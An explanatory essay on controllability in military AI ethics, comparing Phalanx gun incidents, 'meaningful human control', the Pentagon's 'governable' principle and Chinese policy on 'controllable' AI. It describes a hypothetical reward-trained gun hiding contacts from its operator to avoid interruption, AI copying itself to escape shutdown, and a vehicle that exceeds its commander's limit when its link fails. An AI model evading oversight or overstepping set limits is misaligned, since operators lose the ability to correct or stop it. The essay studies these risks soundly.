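# Controllability in military AI ethics and its relation to civilian AI safety

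## What it means to control a weapon or an AI system

Controllability is the ability of authorised people to monitor a system and correct or stop it. Armed forces ask for this, or something close to it, before they put artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons or software that proposes targets. Researchers in AI safety, the civilian field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, want what sounds like the same property in the general-purpose models that companies build. The two groups arrived at the idea separately and often mean different things by it.

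The Phalanx, a ship's air-defence gun, shows most of the difficulties of control. The US Navy first installed the radar-guided 20-millimetre gun on a ship in 1980. It is meant to stop missiles that have got past all the ship's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a public fact sheet, it can on its own search for a target, evaluate it, track it, fire at it and assess whether it has destroyed it. It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, which lasts about twenty seconds. The crew works it from a control panel in one of two modes. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer runs the whole sequence, though the operator can still override it and break off the engagement.

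### Stopping, understanding and authority

Whether a captain controls a ship's gun in automatic mode depends on what "control" means. The word may mean that someone can stop or correct the gun, that someone understands the gun and the situation around the ship well enough to know when to do so, or that someone has the authority to give orders about it. A crew can have one of these without the others.

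How useful an override is depends on how much time the operator has. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces. The missile came within a nautical mile of the ship, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), and was seconds from impact, according to Lendon's CNN story *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. An Iraqi missile in 1991 flew at 605 knots, according to Military Wiki's volunteer-written page *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*, and at that speed a missile crosses a nautical mile in six seconds. An operator can hit a switch in six seconds, but that may not be long enough to find out whether the switch needs hitting, so most of the captain's control lies in the earlier decision to select automatic mode.

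Holding a weapon back is not always the safe choice either. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew of the frigate USS Stark had the ship's Phalanx gun in standby when an Iraqi aircraft attacked in 1987, and the first missile struck about a minute later.

The crew of the Japanese destroyer Yugiri lacked the understanding they needed to control their weapon in 1996. During an exercise in the Pacific, the ship's Phalanx gun shot down a US Navy attack aircraft that was towing a target for it. Both aviators ejected and survived. People first blamed a mechanical fault, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the Japanese inquiry instead found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone had confirmed the aircraft's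 position, and that the captain had missed the mistake. The crew could have held fire, but they lacked the one fact they needed to know that they should.

Sometimes the missing knowledge is about the machine itself. In the 1991 attack, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic target-acquisition mode when the battleship USS Missouri, a few miles away, released chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses a missile's radar. The gun locked on to the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri without injuring anyone, if Military Wiki has the details right. To use that mode safely near a friendly ship, a captain had to know that the ship's chaff could draw the gun's fire. The knowledge also has to reach whoever makes the decision. After the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified and shot down a US fighter in December 2024, the navy's investigation blamed thin joint training, poor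 cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, according to the defence publisher Janes.

The remaining part of control is authority. *Weapon Posture 1*, an old US Navy training slide available online from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a state of readiness that allows automatic tracking and engagement "at command discretion". This state is reserved for exercise firings or for when operational commanders direct it. The sailor at the panel can work the switch, but the right to choose its position belongs to the chain of command, the line of people through whom military authority and responsibility pass. Here that line runs from the sailor through the captain to the commanders above. A gun that an intruder on the ship's network could switch off would be easy to stop, but no navy would call it controllable, which is why the definition of controllability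 includes the word "authorised".

### Positions in the loop

Military writers usually describe a person's role by its place in a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, as when the Phalanx is in manual mode. With a human on the loop, a person can watch and intervene, as when an operator sits at the panel while the gun runs automatically. With a human out of the loop, a person can do neither. The labels describe the whole arrangement of people and equipment, so an operator who walks away from the panel takes the human out of the loop without changing the gun.

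An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Phalanx in automatic mode meets that definition. Yet Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) write in *Meaningful Human Command* that it would be hard to point to a fully autonomous weapon in successful use today. The word "fully" explains the difference. They say the debate began with a fear of weapons that roam a wide area for long periods without access to a supervisor, whereas the Phalanx guards a small volume of air and sea around one ship.

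A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. The Phalanx in manual mode comes close to this, so a single switch moves the same machine from one category to the other. Approval gives the operator less control than it seems to if the operator has automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### Why the law looks to people

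The law of war places three duties on those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. These duties fall on people partly because they require judgement, such as deciding what harm is excessive, and partly because someone must answer for a breach and a weapon cannot be put on trial. Naming an officer as responsible is not enough. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity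 and opportunity, so a person who lacked these would be unfair to prosecute and probably impossible to convict. The captain of a ship with a Phalanx does most of this work before the weapon fires, by establishing what civil traffic is in the area, whether automatic mode is acceptable there, and who is watching the panel.

### Control in civilian AI safety

Civilian researchers divide the subject differently, into alignment, corrigibility and human oversight. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its designers or users intend. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down without resisting. Human oversight consists of the people who watch what the system does, the records they read, and the points at which they can step in.

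The Phalanx runs a fixed program and has no means of opposing its own override. Suppose engineers replaced that program with a capable learning system and rewarded it for every missile destroyed. Each time an operator made it hold fire, it would lose reward. If it could also plan, it could raise its score by keeping a contact off the operator's screen until after the shot. This incentive would arise without malice or deliberate design, because the system would be pursuing a goal that an operator can interrupt. Technical work on corrigibility tries to remove the incentive.

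Learning systems also pick up goals that nobody chose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell the case of an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very accurately. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Good test results hid the error, and the problem is hard in more capable systems for the same reason.

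Military policy and alignment research grew out of different concerns. Military policy developed from accidents like the Yugiri's, from the law, and from command responsibility, the principle that commanders answer for what their forces do. It usually treats failure as a tool malfunctioning or a person making a mistake. Alignment research grew out of the worry that a capable system may pursue the wrong goal and that people may then be unable to stop it. Alignment researchers have therefore focused mostly on the machine, and often write of "the operator" or "the user" as though it hardly mattered who that was. In an armed force it matters a great deal, and rules determine who that person is before anyone uses the system.

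### Meaningful human control

The best-known attempt to say how much control is enough is meaningful human control, a term from the weapons debate. It is the demand that people keep enough understanding, time and power over a weapon to be responsible for what it does. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and note that by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks. It still has no agreed definition. The United States has criticised it as subjective, and its own directive refers to human judgment instead. The purpose of the phrase is clearer. According to Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, the right kind of control should prevent responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

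Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to specify what "meaningful human control" requires. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person may be there only to press a button when a light comes on. They draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's idea of guidance control, from the philosophy of free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. That process is usually within one person's mind, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to include machines, designers and commanders, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

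The paper's tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is counterfactual and adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A gun that fires at a missile passes only if it would have held fire had the object been an airliner, and would have responded correctly across a reasonable range of other circumstances. Tracking failed on the Jarrett because the captain had the gun ready for the incoming missile, but the gun responded to chaff. Engineers can improve tracking by building a better system or by simplifying its surroundings. The paper's example is a separate lane for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. A captain can do the same by using automatic mode only where no friendly aircraft fly.

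Tracing requires that the system's behaviour can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understood what it could do and that others could rightly hold them accountable for it. A drunk driver, for example, cannot avoid the crash but is responsible for it because they chose to drink beforehand. Similarly, a captain who could not have intervened in six seconds may be responsible for the shot because they had chosen automatic mode, provided they knew what the mode does.

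The most useful part of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is the requirement that at least one person both understand the machine and accept responsibility for the outcome. A gun's programmers might know its limits exactly but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept full responsibility but overestimate the gun. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as a responsibility gap because no single person meets both conditions, even though everyone has a defined role.

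Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between two others they discuss. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens, a standard the Phalanx can never meet in automatic mode. Roorda thinks that proper targeting procedures beforehand, such as NATO's, are enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle that control need not be close in time or space, but they doubt that commanders, as currently trained, understand these systems well enough for the procedures to work.

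The account does not settle whose reasons the system should track, a limit its authors accept. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, because the weapon serves the commander's reasons and the commander is clearly responsible. Control of this kind is necessary for acceptable behaviour but does not guarantee it. Neither condition explicitly requires an off switch. Tracking is closer to what AI researchers call alignment than to corrigibility, and even if a system usually tracks reasons well, people still need a way to stop it when it does not.

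### The case for "meaningful human command"

Hepworth and colleagues, writing from Australia, want to replace the phrase "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". The term comes from S. Kate Devitt, who in 2023 proposed that commanders set limits on a weapon's actions in advance, much as patients leave instructions for their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues instead tie it to mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Australian doctrine already treats command as the broader idea, covering responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, and control as a narrower authority over part of what subordinate units do. Under their proposal, the machine would become a limited kind of subordinate that commanders could have confidence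 in, but without the mutual trust of human teams.

Their case against control is practical. A person who must be able to intervene at any moment needs a constant data link, and an enemy will jam that link or attack through it. Waiting for a person also loses the speed that made the machine useful. Clear advance instructions may well be more useful than nominal supervision on a battlefield where links fail anyway.

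Some of the dispute, though, is about how to define meaningful human control. Hepworth and colleagues define it as a supervisory relationship with direct oversight and intervention, while tracking and tracing do not require such close supervision. The two papers do conflict over responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues hold that the supposed responsibility gap is illusory, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to a weapon's deployment. But the programmers and commanders who each misjudge the other's part form such a chain, and none of them meets the tracing condition.

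Hepworth and colleagues illustrate command with an invented story in which an uncrewed ground vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander has told it to put concealment before speed and to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, the detour adds 7 per cent, and the vehicle's message reporting this does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The message arrives partway along, the commander approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as the initiative one would want from a good human subordinate, though they grant that the vehicle exceeded its limit.

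In the story, losing the link loosens the limit just when nobody can correct a mistake. That seems right in the case of a casualty and a fallen tree. But a captain might set an automatic gun to protect the ship while holding fire along a bearing that airliners use. If the connection to the control panel fails just as something fast appears on that bearing, and the mission's purpose overrides its limits, the gun fires. Hepworth and colleagues want testers to certify a machine's behaviour within bounds before anyone relies on it, but their story does not distinguish the limits a machine may stretch from those it must keep even if the mission fails.

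## The Pentagon's "governable" principle and its spread to allies

In February 2020 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since 2025) adopted five ethical principles for AI. The last, "governable", means something close to controllable. A governable system can detect its own unintended behaviour and can be disengaged or deactivated. The drafters deliberately left open whether a person must do the disengaging.

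In July 2018, the department asked the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory panel led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to propose principles. The Pentagon had a practical reason to want them. Protests among Google's staff that year had led the company to leave Project Maven, which uses algorithms to interpret aerial images. PBS reported that a senior general later said the principles were helping to win back the technology industry. Over fifteen months, the board held public listening sessions, consulted more than a hundred experts and ran a wargame that drew on classified information. On 31 October 2019, it recommended that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

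### Three versions of one sentence

The Defense Innovation Board amended the sentence on governable systems during its final meeting, and the Department of Defense rewrote it again before adopting it. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* records the draft, the board's *AI Principles* contains the final recommendation, and the department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* gives the official text.

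| | Board's draft | Board's final text | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is committed | AI systems "should be designed and engineered" | The same | "The department will design and engineer" |
| What to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | The same | "unintended consequences" |
| Who or what stops the system | "disengage or deactivate", by nobody in particular | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "disengage or deactivate", by nobody in particular |
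| What counts as a reason to stop | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | The same | "unintended behavior" |

Read literally, the draft asked the AI system to notice that something was going wrong and shut it down. Milo Medin, a board member from Google, said that the draft had always allowed for a person to do this, but that his colleague Danny Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". Adding the word did not make human control a requirement, because the final text reads "human or automated", so an automatic mechanism is enough by itself. A gun that cut out automatically under certain conditions would be governable even if its crew had no switch to stop it, though it would not be controllable.

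The board accepted that because of speed. According to Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, its members debated in public whether people should be able to turn off a weapon after activating it, but a weapon slow enough for a person to interrupt would often be too slow to do its job. A ship's gun, for example, might have six seconds to hit a missile. Medin pointed out that the automatic mechanism need not be intelligent. Conventional software with fixed if-then rules could monitor the less predictable AI, or hardware could make some actions physically impossible, like the gear that kept old fighter planes from shooting their own propellers.

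The board also did not insist that every system have a complete off switch. It noted that the Pentagon might already use weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the department. In the same footnote, the board granted that fears of systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable". The wording was a compromise between the two concerns.

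The department permitted the same designs after it dropped "human or automated", because the new wording doesn't specify who or what switches a system off and so allows both. The change removed the only reminder that a person might need a switch, but the department also made an explicit commitment by replacing "should be designed" with what it "will" do.

Replacing "harm or disruption" with "consequences" widened the principle. The board had already defined "harm" broadly to include damage to communications and to the department's ability to make decisions, but "consequences" also covers harmless effects. This makes the detector harder to build, because an engineer can list harms and watch for each one but can't list every unintended consequence.

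The removal of "escalatory" matters even though the adopted text still strictly covers escalation as a form of unintended behaviour. Escalation can happen while each machine does what its designers intended. Suppose that two rival cyber-defence systems each answer a probe with a slightly stronger one. Both are following their specifications, so a detector that checks each system against its own specification would not flag the exchange, even as it grows into something neither side wanted. As remedies, the board had proposed limits on how much force a system may use, separation of AI cyber systems from one another, and layers of authorisation, modelled on the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges. An engineer reading the adopted sentence has no particular reason to think of them.

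### What an engineer would have to build

To build a system that follows the principle, an engineer needs a description of the system's intended function, a way to detect departures from it, a way to stop the system, and a safe state for it to stop in. The adopted wording covers all of these except the safe state.

The description comes first because nobody can recognise unintended behaviour without a statement of what was intended. The board's "reliable" principle calls for an explicit, well-defined domain of use. Board members conceded that this domain can be very hard to define for systems that keep learning after deployment.

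Building a detector is even harder. The board wanted systems to recognise when they do not know something and when they are outside their intended domain, though it thought this less important for low-risk, mature applications. The classifier that mistook snow for wolves shows the difficulty, since nothing in its output would have revealed the error. Breaking Defense objected in 2019 that existing AI could not diagnose itself in this way. Medin's separate monitor avoids this objection but catches only failures that someone anticipated. The board therefore asked developers to catalogue possible failures, including enemy manipulation, unmodelled influences, and changes that a system makes to itself.

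A system that learns from rewards may learn to avoid interruption, as the imagined learning version of the Phalanx gun did. On this problem, the board drew directly on civilian research into corrigibility, citing a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, as evidence that such systems can learn to behave optimally even when operators interrupt them. The board still called safe interruption "no easy task" for systems that learn continually.

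Designers also have to choose the state in which the system stops. For example, an armed quadcopter might be flying home over a town when its monitor finds that the software that identifies objects on the ground has begun to make mistakes. If the monitor cuts all power, the drone and its weapon fall on the town. Hovering only delays the fall until the battery runs out. An immediate landing might put the drone on a busy road or in enemy hands. Flying home is probably safest, provided that navigation does not depend on the faulty software. A sensible designer would have the monitor lock the weapon at once and keep the motors running.

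So this drone needs at least two kinds of stop, one for the weapon and one for flight. The right choice also depends on where the drone is and what has failed. If its navigation failed over open sea and it drifted towards an airliner's route, cutting the power might be best. Even locking a weapon is not always safe. The USS Stark's defensive gun was in standby when a missile struck the ship.

The board's explanatory text partly addresses this. It recommends "graceful failure" for complex systems, and says that a system in doubt should in some cases "reach back" to a human operator for guidance and in others halt. The principle itself includes none of these recommendations. A contractor could supply a drone that can be stopped only by cutting its power and claim that it meets the principle as worded.

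### Allies

*Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) surveyed US allies eighteen months after the Pentagon adopted its principles and found that no other country had adopted ethical principles for AI in defence. France and Australia had published the most developed views, Britain and Canada were some way behind, and Germany and the Netherlands had barely begun. Many allies were trying either to copy the American approach or to distinguish their own from it.

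Stanley-Lockman argues for agreement among allies because those that start from different ethical and legal assumptions may field similar systems under different authorisations and rules of engagement, and their forces may then be unable to operate together. In the case of governable systems, an officer whose troops work beside another country's drone needs to know who can stop it and what it does when it stops.

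NATO adopted its own principles later in 2021, including one it calls governability. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which is not legally binding and which governments outside NATO can also endorse.

Britain set out its ethical principles in a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and has since added rules and officers to apply them. JSP 936, issued in 2024, is an internal rulebook on "dependable AI" and is now the Ministry of Defence's main policy framework on the subject. According to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), each of its organisations then nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure that the organisation has the processes and escalation routes to show that it has dealt with each principle. This makes a particular person responsible, but it does not show that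 any given system can be stopped.

*What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a training card written with the ministry's science laboratory for its AI developers, sets a more demanding test than the American sentence. It uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition, that A controls B only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. An off switch gives access to only one of those states. Following the ethicist Deane Baker, the card adds that a user who does not know a device has an off switch, or how to work it, does not control the device, even if a better-informed colleague would. By this standard, the drone's operator would need to be able to choose between landing and flying home, and to know which of them the stop button produces. However, the card is meant to start discussion in project teams and is not binding.

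### The charge of ethics-washing

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, told reporters in 2020 that she worried the American principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", a way of looking ethical without accepting limits. She cited the "responsible" principle, which calls for personnel to exercise "appropriate" judgment, a word she said "is open to a lot of interpretations". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, replied that the principles were deliberately broad because specific restrictions could become outdated and limit soldiers' ability to act.

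Shanahan has a point about keeping principles broad, because a rule about one kind of neural network would have become outdated since 2020. But broad principles are defensible only if someone then writes the detailed guidance, so Suchman's charge has to be tested against the department's later work. The charge also applies less to "governable" than to "responsible", because a tester can check whether a machine stops, though whoever writes the requirements still decides what counts as unintended behaviour.

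In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, reaffirmed the Pentagon's five AI principles in a memorandum and added six tenets for carrying them out, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. A strategy with 64 efforts followed. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that 29 of them were incomplete as of April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and the council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

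The GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Monitoring bears directly on the "governable" principle, because if nobody watches a system, its failures go undetected unless the system detects them itself.

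Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The figures also measure paperwork and staffing, not how many systems would stop on command. They fit a sincere but understaffed policy better than one meant only for appearances, though the difference may not matter much to a soldier next to one of these machines. A department interested only in appearances would be unlikely to set itself 64 tasks and finish more than half.

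### Whether the principle still binds the Pentagon

In late 2026 the five principles are still guidance, and little compels anyone to follow them. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* lists them, along with the six tenets, among the policies the department has adopted. But no statute backs their wording, and the department's current leadership has different priorities.

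In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) that neither mentions nor revokes the Pentagon's five AI principles. Under "responsible AI", the strategy rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses, and it orders officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech that month in which Hegseth said that the days of "equitable AI" were gone and that responsible AI now meant truthful systems, used securely and within the law. The speech comes close to repudiating the "equitable" principle but does not challenge "governable", and a White House memorandum of June 2026 calls for fielded systems to be "controllable".

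The strategy deals with responsible AI under a separate heading from the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, so it does not quite support Defense One's (2026) reading that responsible AI and ethics are among them. The blockers do include "test and evaluation and certification", which would show whether a system can detect a fault and stop. Hegseth also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A programme manager could therefore ask for a waiver from any internal rule that implements the governable principle.

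The department can make AI principles binding by writing them into contracts. In October 2026 it issued contract language that requires large language models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, these terms are material requirements of the contract, and a contractor has fifteen business days to answer a written notice of a violation. The 2021 tenets have no such force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told KJZZ that they amount to a memo, which shows what the department wants done but is "not a department instruction".

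## China's use of "controllable" for civilian and military AI

Chinese officials use the same word, *kekong* (可控, "controllable"), for chatbots and weapons, whereas the Pentagon chose its own word, "governable", for military AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) presents China's views on AI in armed forces to the United Nations. In the original Chinese, its stated aim is AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). A framework that Chinese standards bodies issued for civilian AI later that year uses the same three adjectives in the same order.

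In Chinese texts on AI, "controllable" can mean that users can control a product, developers can control what a model writes, soldiers can control a weapon, or the state can control a technology and its supply. The term is therefore unclear unless the reader knows who is supposed to control what.

### Users, developers and the state

In September 2021 a state committee, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, made "controllability and trustworthiness" one of six basic requirements for AI. Its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) requires that people be free to accept or refuse an AI service, to withdraw from it at any time and to "terminate AI system operations at any time". Much of this is consumer choice rather than controllability, because a system keeps running for other users when one person refuses it.

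The right to terminate comes closer, but the committee gave it to "humans" without saying which ones. A provider with millions of users can't let each of them shut down the whole service. Presumably it would let them end their own sessions and keep the power to shut down the service for itself. The committee named no penalty for ignoring the norms and no way of enforcing them.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, lists the risk of foreign governments using export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. It also lists the risk of AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to "seize control from humans".

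TC260 classified the first of these under supply-chain security, not controllability. But Chinese industrial policy joins the two ideas in the phrase *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", which describes technology that foreigners cannot withhold. Here "controllable" means that the Chinese state controls access to the technology, which has almost nothing to do with whether anyone can stop a machine. For example, a model that nobody can switch off could run on Chinese-made chips.

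TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released a revised AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025 (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, 2025). Both bodies work under the country's main internet regulator, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the framework (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). The 2024 version listed uncontrollable AI last among its risks, while the revision adds an appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control. The drafters want people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and they suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

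Those measures are much closer to controllability in the strict sense than the first remedy TC260 listed for this group of risks in 2024, which was to filter training data and verify outputs. Filtering may improve a system's behaviour, but it doesn't give anyone a way to stop the system. One-click control, however, is hardest to provide in the case the drafters describe, because an AI system that has copied itself to other computers can no longer be stopped with one switch. The drafters also list "value alignment" among their principles, so they don't rely on the switch alone.

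Elsewhere, the revised framework applies controllability to text, with developers expected to filter a model's inputs and outputs to ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety of generated content". Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they describe the fear behind the framework as AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". When controllability refers to content, a chatbot that reliably avoids a forbidden subject is controllable even if its user cannot correct anything it does.

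The framework is not binding, but that may change soon. Four months after the first version, TC260 had a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in force.

### Soldiers over a weapon

Three months after the ethical norms, China published its position on military AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) states that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control" and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". The second demand is weaker than the first, because a state can make an effort and fail. The official English version also uses "manageability" where one might expect "controllability".

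China asks here that a person be able to suspend the weapon, whereas the Pentagon's principle allows an automatic mechanism to stop it. The ministry did not specify who that person should be. It wrote that humans bear final responsibility and that operators need training, but it did not mention commanders or describe a chain of command. It also set no minimum for how much time or knowledge the person needs, so a Phalanx gun in automatic mode would meet this standard even when the incoming missile is six seconds away.

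### The test for "unacceptable" weapons

China was more exact in August 2022, when it submitted its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The paper divides these weapons into unacceptable ones, which states would ban, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. It defines unacceptable weapons by five characteristics.

The test can be applied to a hypothetical armed drone that patrols an area and attacks whatever its software recognises as a military vehicle. Nobody approves the targets, but an operator can call the drone off by radio. Its software does not change after launch.

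| Criterion | China's definition | The patrolling drone |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A sufficient lethal charge, and the means to use it | Meets it |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Unclear: nobody chooses the targets, but somebody could intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to end the operation once it has started | Does not meet it |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Does not meet it if the recognition software works |
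| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Does not meet it |

China proposes to ban only weapons that have "all of the five" characteristics, and the drone lacks several of them. A working radio stop command would be enough to exempt it, even if engineers changed the drone so that it fired at anything that moved and rewrote its own software during use. The definition also does not require the operator to see what the drone is about to hit, so a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding a radio receiver and a stop button.

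Even a weapon that nobody can stop may fall outside China's ban, which covers only weapons that meet all five criteria. A simple buried landmine is lethal, works without human involvement, cannot be called off and kills whoever steps on it, but it falls outside the ban because it does not learn. Mines have their own rules in a protocol to the same weapons convention, and China (2025) describes itself as a full party to the convention and all five protocols. If lethal weapons are sorted by whether they meet each of the other four criteria, there are sixteen possible kinds, and the ban covers one. Not all sixteen make sense as machines, but the proportion gives a fair idea of how much remains permitted.

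China says that the characteristics "should include but not limited to" the five. If a weapon must have all of them to be banned, adding a sixth would exempt any weapon that lacked it. The open-ended wording would then allow a narrower ban, although it sounds as though it allows a wider one.

There is a reasonable argument for combining some of the criteria, but it doesn't justify requiring all five. An artillery shell is lethal and nobody can recall it, so a ban on everything that cannot be terminated would ban artillery. China also argues that broad prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence, and that autonomy in one part of an attack need not make the attack indiscriminate. States could address these concerns with fewer criteria, for example by banning lethal weapons that choose their own targets and cannot be stopped, which would still allow artillery shells.

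The fourth criterion narrows the proposal further. Indiscriminate attacks already breach the duty of distinction, so China's ban would cover only weapons that nobody could lawfully use as designed. The ban might still be useful if it stopped states from building them. China's model is the protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed a weapon before armies had used it much.

Acceptable weapons face a stricter standard of control. They may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. The patrolling drone could qualify if its software is good enough and its radio link holds, because a human on the loop is sufficient. Without the radio link, the same drone would fit neither category, because it would not have all five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon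 and people could not suspend it. China does not say what should happen to weapons that fit neither category, and it leaves each country to decide its own measures for acceptable weapons.

Software that proposes targets is even harder to classify. China says that autonomy outside the "killing chain", such as in reconnaissance drones, raises no humanitarian concern, but two paragraphs later in the same document it lists observation as the first link in that chain.

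### Chinese military practice and writing

Outside observers can check very little of this against what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, does. In *"AI weapons" in Chinese military innovation*, Kania (2020) described heavy investment in robotics, swarms and machine learning, and found that weapons advertised as "autonomous" or "intelligentized" mostly built on China's existing strengths in uncrewed systems and missiles. Their sophistication was difficult to judge from outside. That assessment is more than six years old, a long time in this field.

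More recently, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in an interview for *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. He said that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A rule that people must be able to suspend a weapon does not prevent this reliance, known as automation bias. But Liao is an outside analyst describing the PLA's aims, which may differ from how its officers use the software today.

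Official statements add little new. Wu Qian, a spokesman for the Chinese Ministry of National Defense, said in November 2023 that weapon systems must always remain under human control. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called military AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Neither described a particular weapon, the controls its operator uses or the orders the operator follows. Public fact sheets and accounts of accident inquiries exist for the Phalanx, but the evidence on China consists of diplomatic papers and foreign assessments, which establish little beyond what China tells other governments.

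Chinese legal scholars write about control in some detail. Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute in Beijing, found no established Chinese definition of "loss of control" for AI when he wrote Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He proposed that control is lost when a system fails to follow the objectives people intended, or when people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition is a failure of alignment and the second a failure of controllability. Either is enough, so by his definition control was lost when the USS Jarrett's gun locked on to another ship's chaff, whether or not the crew could have stopped it.

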